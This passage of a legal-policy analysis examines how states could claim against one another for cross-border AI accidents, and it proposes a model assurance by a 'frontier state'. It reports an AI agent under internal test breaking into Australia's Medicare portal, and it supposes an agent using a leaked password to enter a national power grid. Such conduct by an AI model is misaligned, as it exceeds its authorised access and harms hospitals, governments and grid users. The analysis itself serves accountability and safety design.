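Standing is the right to bring a claim. Under the articles on state responsibility, which the United Nations General Assembly annexed to a resolution in 2001, a state counts as "injured" if another state breaks an obligation owed to it individually. A treaty between two countries creates such obligations, and so does a binding promise from one government to another. A legally binding assurance against accidents would therefore settle the recipient state's standing in advance.

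Some obligations are owed to a group of states or to the whole international community. A state is then injured if the breach **specially affects** it, meaning it suffers in a way most others do not. If oil spreads across the high seas, for example, the countries whose beaches it reaches are specially affected. A state is also injured if the breach radically changes the position of every other state owed the obligation. A breach of a treaty to stop training models above a certain size might have this effect, because one government's cheating could defeat the treaty's purpose for all the others.

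An injured state can ask for every remedy, including compensation, but it must notify the other state of its claim. A public complaint is not enough, and neither is reserving the right to claim, as Britain did after Chernobyl. If Australia claimed on behalf of a private hospital, the hospital would normally have to try the American courts first, provided they offered an effective remedy. Australia could claim for damage to its own systems without going to those courts first.

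Several states may share responsibility, as when a Californian developer runs its agent in an Icelandic data centre. The victim can claim against either the United States or Iceland, but it cannot recover the same loss twice. In 1989 Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had also governed the island. The International Court of Justice let the case proceed. Australia settled, and the other two governments later contributed to the settlement.

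A state that has lost nothing can still sometimes bring a claim if the obligation is **erga omnes**, meaning owed to the international community as a whole. In 1970 the Court gave the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples. An uninjured state can demand that the breach stop, ask for guarantees that it will not happen again, and seek reparation for the victims, but it cannot claim money for itself. After Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal in 1921, Japan, which had no economic interest in the voyage, asked only for a declaration, while France won damages because a French company had borne the loss.

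### From the atmosphere to AI

In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that each state owes all others a duty (an obligation erga omnes) to protect the climate and other parts of the environment from greenhouse gases. It reasoned that all states have a common interest in "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". Tuvalu could therefore complain about a large emitter's policies without first proving its own losses.

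The Court added that this covers "in particular" the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm. Those words are more convincing when read narrowly, because the passage is about greenhouse gases and the Court based its conclusion on things that all states share. A broader reading would make the duty erga omnes whatever the source of the harm, so Fiji could complain about an American AI agent in an Australian hospital, even though the hospital's server has an owner and is in one country.

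The reasoning would be a much better fit for an accident that threatened everybody. If an AI system running an automated laboratory released a virus that could spread around the world, no state could fully protect itself, and all would have an interest in how the laboratory's home state regulated it. A court could extend the climate reasoning to such a risk, although none has yet. If exposure to risk is enough for a claim, a state that had suffered no harm could then demand better precautions.

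A state with standing would still need a court with jurisdiction. In 1995 the International Court of Justice agreed that the right of peoples to self-determination is erga omnes, but it refused to decide Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor. To do so, it would have had to rule on the lawfulness of Indonesia's conduct, and Indonesia had not consented to its jurisdiction.

### International courts and the need for consent

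The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. They can consent through a general declaration, a treaty clause, or an agreement to submit a particular case, under Article 36 of the court's statute (see Tomuschat's 2019 commentary on the article).

Fewer than 80 of the 193 UN members have a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Australia's dates from 2002 and applies only in relation to "any other State accepting the same obligation", according to the text in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank (*Statuut van het Internationaal Gerechtshof*). States cannot use this route to sue the United States or China. The United States ended its declaration in the 1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it, and China's government announced in 1972 that it did not recognise the declaration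 its Nationalist predecessor had made in 1946.

**Treaty clauses.** The International Court of Justice accepted that Costa Rica could sue Nicaragua under the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty on settling disputes in the Americas. The United States signed that treaty but never ratified it. Germany brought the LaGrand case against the United States under a protocol on consular relations, but the United States withdrew from the protocol in 2005.

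China is more exposed to claims over harm at sea, because it has joined the Law of the Sea Convention and the United States has not. If a Chinese AI system steered a tanker onto a foreign reef, the coastal state could probably start an arbitration without China's permission, though it might gain little from it. The Philippines won an arbitration against China under the Convention in 2016, and the tribunal found that China had damaged coral reefs, but China refused to take part and rejected the award.

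Two states can agree at any time to send a particular dispute to the International Court of Justice or to arbitrators, as the United States and Canada did over the Trail smelter. A state can also file a case and invite its opponent to accept the Court's jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands tried this in 2014 against countries with nuclear weapons, but neither the United States nor China accepted.

The UN General Assembly can ask the Court for an **advisory opinion** on a legal question without the consent of the states concerned, and no state can veto the request. This is the only route to the Court now open against both countries. The climate opinion took about 28 months from the Assembly's request. The Court would probably answer a question about AI in general terms, as it did in the climate case. An opinion could still settle whether the duty of prevention covers digital harm, which is the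 largest legal doubt in Australia's case. It might also disappoint the states that asked for it.

For an accident with thousands of victims, governments could set up a claims commission to process claims in bulk. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council created one that paid about $52 billion from Iraqi oil revenues, including money for neighbouring countries to study the environmental damage. But the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council could not create a commission for an accident in either country without that country's agreement.

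### Suing a government in a national court

A victim might try a local court instead, but **state immunity** generally prevents one country's courts from judging another country's government. Exceptions vary by country. Australian law allows claims against foreign states for death, personal injury and damage to tangible property, but only if the act or omission took place in Australia. In the hospital example, the regulators' failure happened in the United States, and the deleted records probably aren't tangible property.

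American courts are not much more promising. Federal law lets people sue the US government for some kinds of negligence, but not for injuries suffered abroad or for officials' policy choices, which would probably include a decision not to regulate AI.

Missouri's lawsuit against China over the COVID-19 pandemic shows how far a claim against a foreign state can get. An appeals court held that immunity barred most of the suit, but it allowed a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment, because it treated the hoarding as commercial activity. In 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion. China had not taken part in the case, and to collect the award Missouri had to find Chinese property that it could legally seize.

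### Suing or prosecuting the company

A private developer has no such immunity, so it is easier to sue. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that lawsuits over the 2026 break-ins are possible, but some legal experts expect any criminal case to face an extremely high burden. There is no evidence that the companies designed their models to break into other networks. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that accountability will depend on what the companies knew, how well they understood what could happen, and what guardrails they had.

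The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, shows the difficulty of bringing a claim. A victim can sue if its losses, including the cost of responding and assessing the damage, reach $5,000 in a year. Australia could probably meet that threshold. But the statute requires intentional access and expressly rules out suits for negligently designed software. Sokhansanj (2026) suggests in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may need to act.

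Ordinary negligence law is a better basis for a claim because it doesn't require intent. Australia could sue OpenAI in Australia, where the company has staff, or in California. If it won in Australia and OpenAI refused to pay, it could ask a Californian court to enforce the award. American courts will often enforce foreign damages awards but generally not foreign fines, so the planned penalties from Australia's new safety regulator will be easiest to collect from companies with money in Australia.

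### What a claimant can ask for

In a claim between states, the articles on state responsibility provide for the following remedies.

- **Cessation.** The state must end a breach that is still going on. The agent may have stopped long ago, but if the government still doesn't regulate its developers properly, the breach continues.
- **Guarantees of non-repetition.** These are due only if circumstances require them. In LaGrand, the Court was satisfied with a programme the United States had already begun to inform foreign prisoners of their rights. In its 2015 judgment on the San Juan River, the International Court of Justice saw no need for any guarantees from Nicaragua.
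- **Restitution.** The state must restore the earlier situation, unless that is impossible or far too burdensome. It could, for example, pay for rebuilding a hospital's records from backups.
- **Compensation.** This covers any damage that can be valued in money, including proven lost profits. International law does not recognise punitive damages, so Weil's proposal to use them against AI companies would have no counterpart between states. A victim that carelessly left a known weakness in its software might also receive less.
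- **Satisfaction.** For injury that money cannot repair, the state may have to acknowledge the breach or apologise. A court's declaration that it acted wrongfully can be enough.

OpenAI's apology to Australia is not satisfaction in the legal sense, because it came from the company and not from the United States.

### The price of a wetland

In 2018 the International Court of Justice awarded compensation for environmental damage for the first time. Nicaragua had dug channels through a Costa Rican wetland and felled nearly 300 trees. The Court had given the two governments a year to agree on a sum, but they failed. Costa Rica asked for $6.7 million, according to Business Recorder's *UN court orders Nicaragua to pay $379,000 to Costa Rica* (2018), and the Court awarded less than 6 per cent of that.

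| Part of the award | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost environmental goods and services | 120,000.00 |
| Restoring the wetland | 2,708.39 |
| Inspecting the damage and preventing more | 236,032.16 |
| Interest | 20,150.04 |
| **Total** | **378,890.59** |

Costa Rica's experts valued the lost trees at almost $2.9 million by pricing 50 years of benefits such as timber, cleaner air and wildlife habitat. Nicaragua proposed at most about $35,000, the cost of conserving a similar area until the wetland recovered. The judges assessed the wetland as a whole and settled on $120,000. They adopted neither side's method and gave no formula that another claimant could reuse.

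The largest item in the award, and the most relevant to AI accidents, was the money Costa Rica recovered for inspection flights, satellite images and a dyke that closed one of the channels. This was more generous than the award in Trail Smelter, where the tribunal refused compensation for investigations. A health service could cite Costa Rica's award if it had to pay specialists to trace an AI agent through its network.

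However, the Court would not award compensation for officials' regular salaries, only for temporary and extraordinary staff costs, such as overtime or extra workers hired for the job. According to Information Age, Services Australia's security centre operates around the clock. Much of its analysts' pay for work on the Medicare breach was therefore probably an ordinary expense that Australia could not recover.

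A state can win compensation even when its evidence is poor. In 2022 the Court awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for Uganda's part in a war, out of more than $11 billion claimed. Most of the award consisted of rough overall sums because exact losses were impossible to establish. The judges described such estimates as exceptional, so a state that keeps good records can expect to recover more of its losses.

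Nicaragua paid Costa Rica in full on 8 March 2018, according to ESCR-Net, more than three weeks before the deadline. But Costa Rica had started the case in 2010. Seven years of litigation over a small loss makes little sense for a government unless it also wants to establish a principle.

### Proving the link

To get compensation, a state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice refused to presume this link, but it said a state cannot escape reparation merely because the damage had several causes. So an old, unpatched server would not necessarily defeat a hospital's claim.

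The wrongful act in most AI cases would be a failure to regulate, so the victim would have to show that proper regulation would have made a difference. In the Bosnian genocide case, the Court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide but awarded no compensation, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the killings. Australia would find this easier to show. Toby Walsh told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. A rule requiring this for risky tests would almost certainly have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal, although American lawyers could reply that a test of online research needs the internet.

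Most of the evidence would be in the developer's logs. OpenAI's email to Services Australia offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but a company can choose which evidence it volunteers. The International Court of Justice cannot order a private company to hand over its logs, but it can ask the United States for documents and take note of a refusal. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, it can also draw inferences from circumstantial evidence.

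A national court can do more to obtain evidence. In an American lawsuit, Australia could demand internal documents from OpenAI. American law also lets a federal judge order a company to produce evidence for use in a foreign court, even while the foreign case is still being prepared. The judge can refuse or narrow the request, for example to protect trade secrets. Even so, a victim that mainly wants to know what happened may learn more from a small lawsuit against the company than from a major claim against its government.

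### Protest and countermeasures

A state that can't bring a claim in court can still protest. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations. A protest takes little effort, and if a government addresses it to the frontier state, it also puts that state on notice of the danger.

A government can go further with **retorsion**, which means unfriendly acts that break no obligation. It doesn't have to prove that anyone acted unlawfully. For instance, it could cut back voluntary cooperation on technology, or stop buying a developer's models if its trade agreements allow that.

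A **countermeasure** is an act that would normally be illegal but is allowed as a response to another state's wrongful act. Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, for example, bars customs duties on digital products. Suppose Australia put a duty on American software to make Washington regulate its developers. Under the articles on state responsibility, it would have to meet the following conditions:

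- The United States must actually have committed a wrongful act that injured Australia. OpenAI's conduct alone would not be enough.
- Australia must first ask the United States to comply, give notice of the duty and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- The duty must be in proportion to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. Its purpose must be to obtain compliance, not to punish.
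- Australia may not threaten or use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with diplomats. It must also respect any dispute procedure that applies between the two countries.
- It must end the duty once the United States complies. It must suspend the duty if the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

The International Law Commission warns that a state that misjudges the law acts at its own risk. If a tribunal later decided that the United States had no duty to regulate software, Australia would itself have broken the law. That risk is considerable because governments still dispute whether the duty exists.

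The Commission also recognised that inequality between states makes countermeasures easier to abuse. In 1978, when France blocked a Pan Am service to Paris, the United States moved to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles, and arbitrators later found the American response proportionate. A small country that tried something similar against the United States would probably lose more than it gained. Its larger neighbours could not safely step in on its behalf either. In 2001 the Commission called countermeasures by uninjured states controversial and the practice "embryonic".

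Countermeasures are also too slow to stop an agent that is still running. A victim state can block the agent on its own networks without any special justification. If that fails, it might break into the foreign data centre to shut the agent down and then plead **necessity**, even if the host state has done nothing wrong. It would have to show that this was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that it had not seriously harmed an essential interest of the host state. It could meet this test if the agent was causing a hospital network to fail, but not if the agent was only reading statistics. It might still have to pay for the damage.

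### Australia's options after the Medicare breach

| Option | What Australia could gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ask OpenAI to pay for the clean-up | Money without a trial | No clear duty to pay, and no published total of the costs |
| Sue OpenAI | Damages and internal documents | Proving fault, for a loss that may be smaller than the legal fees |
| Prosecute OpenAI | A conviction and a fine | Proving intent, and a prosecution already looks unlikely |
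| Ask Washington for an explanation or payment | Information, and possibly a settlement | Washington can refuse, and Australia depends on the alliance |
| Take the United States to court or arbitration | A binding ruling | American consent, and a weak case on harm |
| Seek an advisory opinion through the General Assembly | A clearer rule for later accidents | Winning the vote, then a wait of perhaps two years for a non-binding answer |
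| Retaliate | Pressure on Washington | Lawful steps could hurt Australian users of AI, and countermeasures need an American breach |

Asking OpenAI to pay is the best way to recover money. The company has already apologised and offered money for cyber defences. Stone argues that governments should not be left to pay for such clean-ups, and a voluntary payment would respect that principle without a legal ruling. Australia would first have to add up its costs, separating overtime and outside help from ordinary wages.

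Australia could ask Washington for an explanation at the same time. If another agent got in, the answer would help establish what American officials knew. Australia should not wait too long. Germany delayed before bringing the LaGrand case, and the Court said it would have taken the delay into account if Germany had asked for money.

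## Could a frontier state make such an assurance credible?

Australia would have had better options after the Medicare breach if the United States had promised something in advance. A frontier state can make such a promise in roughly three forms. A **political statement**, such as the Paris Call, is quick to agree, but a government that breaks it faces no legal claim. A **treaty** binds both sides and can create a court or a fund, but in the United States a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A **binding unilateral declaration** is a promise that one government makes alone and that binds it under international law. The leading authority on such declarations is the Nuclear Tests case, which began after Australia asked France for an assurance.

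### France promises to stop testing

Between 1966 and 1972 France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, mainly at Mururoa, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia complained that fallout was reaching its territory, and France replied that the amounts were negligible. On 3 January 1973 Australia asked France to stop and to give a formal assurance that it would hold no more atmospheric tests, but France refused.

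In May 1973, Australia and New Zealand each took France to court over its nuclear tests. According to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and never appeared. In June 1973 the judges ordered France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia. France carried out two more series of tests anyway, but in 1974 its officials began to say that atmospheric testing was ending.

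| Date in 1974 | Who spoke | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | President's office | France would be able to test underground once that summer's series was over |
| 10 June | Embassy in New Zealand | The coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events" |
| 25 July | President | This round of atmospheric tests would be the last |
| 16 August | Defence minister | The government had done its best to make the 1974 tests the last in the atmosphere |
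| 25 September | Foreign minister | France had taken steps to test underground from 1975 |
| 11 October | Defence minister | There would be no atmospheric tests in 1975 |

At his October press conference, the defence minister agreed that he had left out the words "in the normal course of events".

In September, Australia's attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, told the Australian Senate that France had given Australia nothing that legally protected it against further tests. The Court disagreed in December. It held that a state binds itself if it publicly promises to behave in a certain way and intends to be bound. The promise need not be in writing, and other states need not accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. The judges read the French statements as a whole, gave most weight to the president's, and concluded that France had promised the whole world to stop the tests.

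Australia had therefore got what it wanted, and the Court found by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object. The Court gave a very similar judgment in New Zealand's case the same day, as the American lawyer Bishop noted in a digest.

France never tested in the atmosphere again. But Australia did not get a ruling on whether the tests had been lawful, and France's promise covered only atmospheric tests. The Court had said that Australia and New Zealand could return to it if the basis of the judgment was affected. New Zealand tried to do so in 1995, when France was about to resume underground testing. The Court rejected the request because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

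The French officials had never said they meant to be legally bound, so the judges inferred that intention. A frontier state's lawyers know the case and could easily add a sentence denying any such intention. A recipient state should ask for an explicit statement that the frontier state intends to be legally bound.

### When a declaration binds

The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) draw on the French case and several others. Under these principles, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind the country by such a declaration. Other ministers and officials can do so in their own field if the state has authorised them.

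An official's promise can bind a state internationally even if the official had no power under domestic law to make it. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note accepting its sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. Colombia later set the note aside under domestic law because the minister had lacked the authority, but it did not challenge the commitment internationally. An American president could likewise commit the United States to paying for AI accidents, although only Congress could provide the money.

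The declaration must be clear and specific, and a court will read it narrowly if its meaning is in doubt. A promise to report AI accidents within 48 hours would add far more to existing law than a promise to "take appropriate measures" against them, which would add almost nothing. The International Law Commission mentions the security assurances that the nuclear powers gave in 1995 to countries without nuclear weapons. Those countries doubted that the statements were binding, and the Commission thought the wording justified their doubts.

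A court may also ask why the two states did not sign an agreement. In 1986 the International Court of Justice refused to treat a remark by Mali's president about a border dispute as binding, partly because Mali and its neighbour could have made a formal agreement. The United States and Australia could also make one. A unilateral declaration is more useful for a frontier state that wants to reassure a hundred countries at once.

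The state cannot arbitrarily withdraw a binding declaration. A court would look at what the declaration said about withdrawal, how far other states had relied on it, and whether circumstances had fundamentally changed. A health ministry that connected its hospitals to American AI because of an assurance would have relied on it heavily, but a fixed notice period for withdrawal would still protect the ministry better than an argument about reliance.

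A state's declaration cannot impose duties on another state unless that state clearly accepts them. A frontier state that wants recipients to keep their software up to date therefore needs their agreement.

### A model assurance

The model below is a declaration that each recipient state accepts in writing. The figures are only illustrative.

1. **Care.** The frontier state will make its developers isolate risky tests from the live internet, monitor their agents for contact with outside systems, keep logs for five years and undergo a yearly independent audit. It will enforce these rules to prevent digital as well as physical harm.
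2. **Notice.** A developer that discovers an accident will tell its government within 24 hours, and the government will tell the affected state within another 24.
3. **Containment.** On a credible request, the frontier state will order the developer to stop the agent within two hours. It will supply the relevant logs and lend engineers free of charge.
4. **Forum.** Either state may take a dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. This consent covers every accident that happens while the assurance is in force.
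5. **Causation.** If the recipient shows that an agent covered by the assurance was inside a system before it failed and could have caused the failure, the arbitrators will presume that it did. The frontier state may prove otherwise.
6. **Compensation.** A fund will pay proven losses up to $500 million for each accident without proof of fault, including $100 million within 30 days. If the frontier state broke its promise of care, it will pay the rest.
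7. **Withdrawal.** The frontier state may withdraw on two years' notice.

France's conduct explains the wording of the forum clause. In January 1974, while Australia's case was pending, France withdrew from the treaty Australia relied on for jurisdiction. A frontier state facing a large claim might be tempted to do something similar.

The causation clause presumes that the agent caused the harm, because the developer would hold most of the evidence. The recipient must still prove that the government was careless if it wants more than the fund pays.

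The $500 million is a minimum. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion of annual AI revenue would raise it in five years. States that distrust each other have set money aside for claims before. In 1981 Iran and the United States, which had no diplomatic relations, agreed on a claims tribunal in The Hague and put $1 billion of Iranian money into an account to pay American claimants. Iran was supposed to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million but stopped doing so in the 1990s. American claimants still received more than $2 billion.

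### Two days without power

Suppose a developer in the frontier state is testing an agent that forecasts electricity demand. While looking for better data, the agent finds a leaked password, enters the control network of a country of five million people, and changes settings there. Power stations disconnect automatically for safety, and the country has no electricity for two days.

| Loss | Millions of dollars |
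|---|---|
| Repairs to the grid | 40 |
| Investigation, and checks on other systems | 20 |
| Deaths and injuries | 30 |
| Spoiled food and medicine | 60 |
| Lost business | 570 |
| **Total** | **720** |

Under existing law, this claim would be much stronger than Australia's, because the harm is physical and plainly significant. The victim would still have to prove that the frontier state had regulated the developer carelessly, and find a court that could hear the case. If a tribunal heard it and followed Trail Smelter on indirect losses, it might exclude the lost business and award about $150 million. A more generous tribunal could add any lost profits that firms could prove.

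| | Existing law | Model assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | No agreed procedure | Order within two hours of a request |
| Forum | Only if the frontier state consents | Arbitration agreed in advance |
| Cause | The victim must prove it, probably without the logs | Presumed unless the frontier state disproves it |
| Payment if the state took care | Nothing from the state | $500 million |
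| Payment if the state was careless | Perhaps $150 million, if a tribunal hears the case | $720 million |

Under the assurance, the victim would have $100 million within a month. Payment of the $220 million above the floor would depend on the government's conduct. If the government had never checked whether developers isolated their tests, it would owe the full amount. If it had inspected this developer properly and the company had deceived it, the victim would have to bear that $220 million itself or sue the company for it.

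The assurance would do little to shorten the blackout, because stopping an agent does not restart a power station. It could also be unfair to the frontier state. If worn-out equipment had failed by coincidence that night, the developer's logs might not be enough to prove it. And if the grid operator had known about the leaked password for months, the arbitrators should be able to reduce the payment.

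### Can the state control its laboratories?

A government's promise of care is worth little if it has no power over the companies. In the United States, that power is growing but still has little basis in federal law. In September, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A letter to Senate leaders published by the American advocacy group ARI (2026) objected that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

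Three proposals in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in ways that matter to a recipient state.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main feature | Main weakness for an assurance |
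|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government may block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before a model's release | Release approval may miss internal tests |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability to third parties for unintended actions | Most measures take 18 months to start |

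The SAFE AI Act would support the model assurance best. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which matters because the agent in the Medicare breach was an internal model. It would also give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately, which a government would need to keep the containment promise.

But none of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the FRONTIER Act began in July with sponsors from both parties, but its Republican co-author has not formally joined the revised version.

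Money and staff matter as well as legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a blueprint for federal rules and warns that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government might test their models faster and more independently than private assessors would.

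Washington has some control even without a statute. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases, and the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. But a later president could quickly drop such policies, so a recipient state should want the powers in legislation.

China's government probably has more control over its developers, but its rules have gaps too. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites China's 2023 rules on generative AI services and its rules on labelling AI-generated content. The 2023 rules apply to what companies offer the public in China, so they would not cover an internal test that went wrong abroad. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed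 up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Those standards could close the gap if they cover internal testing, but they could do little about models that Chinese companies have already published for anyone to download.

Both governments could promise to inspect their laboratories and pass on warnings, and the United States would be much more believable if it passed the SAFE AI Act first. Neither could honestly promise today that its laboratories will cause no accidents abroad.

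### Could recipients check?

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in September that "isolated, unverifiable" voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A state's assurance has the same weakness if nobody can verify it.

A recipient state could ask for the results of each yearly audit and a say in choosing the auditor, an arrangement similar to the monthly reports and inspections at Trail. Developers would resist giving foreign governments access to their models, but an auditor could confirm that tests were isolated from the internet without revealing how a model works.

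Recipients could also set up decoy servers that look like hospital or ministry systems and wait for agents to break in. Suppose agents from the frontier state entered five decoys in a year and the state reported none of the intrusions. If it detected and reported half of all intrusions, the chance of all five going unreported would be only about 3 per cent. The test works only if the recipient can tell whose agents broke in, so the promise of care should also require developers to make their agents identifiable.

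### Would it pay?

The United States has a mixed record of paying for harm it causes to other countries. In 1988 a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, apparently by mistake, and killed 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability, in a settlement that ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. But when the Court ruled in 1986 that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation, the United States refused to pay, and Nicaragua dropped the claim in 1991.

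Like the *Lucky Dragon* and Palomares payments, these cases provide little evidence about whether a state would pay for a private company's accident, particularly if the payment is large and needs a vote in Congress. A fund already held in a foreign bank is much more credible than a promise to find the money later. For any compensation above the $500 million, the recipient would still depend on the frontier state's willingness to obey the arbitrators.

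### Objections to paying

**Money cannot repair a catastrophe.** The model's fund would cover 0.05 per cent of a $1 trillion grid failure, and no payment can bring back the dead. Those responsible might also be unable to pay, because an accident on that scale could bankrupt the developer and might also wreck the frontier state's economy. Tran makes the related point that the consequences of catastrophic AI harm would exceed any single state's capacity to respond.

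This objection is right about the worst accidents. For those, a recipient state should judge an assurance almost entirely by its promises of care and containment. Compensation is still useful for the blackout and for most accidents that could realistically lead to a claim. It may also help prevent larger ones, because a developer that has to pay for a two-day blackout has a reason to fix the weakness that caused it.

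**Paying compensation may make the risk seem acceptable.** The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price. A government that has set aside enough money for compensation might similarly feel free to let its developers take risks.

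The risk is greatest if taxpayers fill the fund, so developers should fill it, and a company that causes an accident should repay what the fund spent. The assurance should also state that payment does not excuse a failure of care. Even then, $500 million may be little to a company worth hundreds of billions, so the government still has to inspect developers.

**A promise may look like an admission of fault.** An official might worry that offering to pay for accidents concedes that the country's AI is dangerous, or that the country already owed the money. In the French case, France maintained throughout that its tests broke no rule of international law, and the Court held that this made no difference to its promise to stop. A frontier state can likewise say that it accepts new obligations without conceding any old ones. Other countries could still cite its assurance as a sign of what a careful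 government does, and some officials may refuse to give one for that reason.

### A say in development instead

Recipient states may want a say in what gets built more than they want compensation. On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants also proposed regional pools of computing power.

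Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be held to account as the makers of aircraft and nuclear technology are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His outline is close to the promises of care and notice in the model, but it is much less specific about who would compensate a country after an accident.

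There is demand for such a framework. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The World Internet Conference also proposes a framework centred on the United Nations, which suggests some support among Chinese experts but does not commit the Chinese government. But a year is very short for a negotiation that needs both Washington and Beijing, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

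A frontier state could give an assurance while those talks continue, and a recipient could accept it without giving up its demand for a say. The frontier state could also agree to consult recipients before its developers deploy a new kind of system that could cause serious harm abroad. Like the downstream state in the reservoir example, the recipients would have no veto. A government that objects to the development of a technology, and not just to its accidents, could reasonably find that inadequate.
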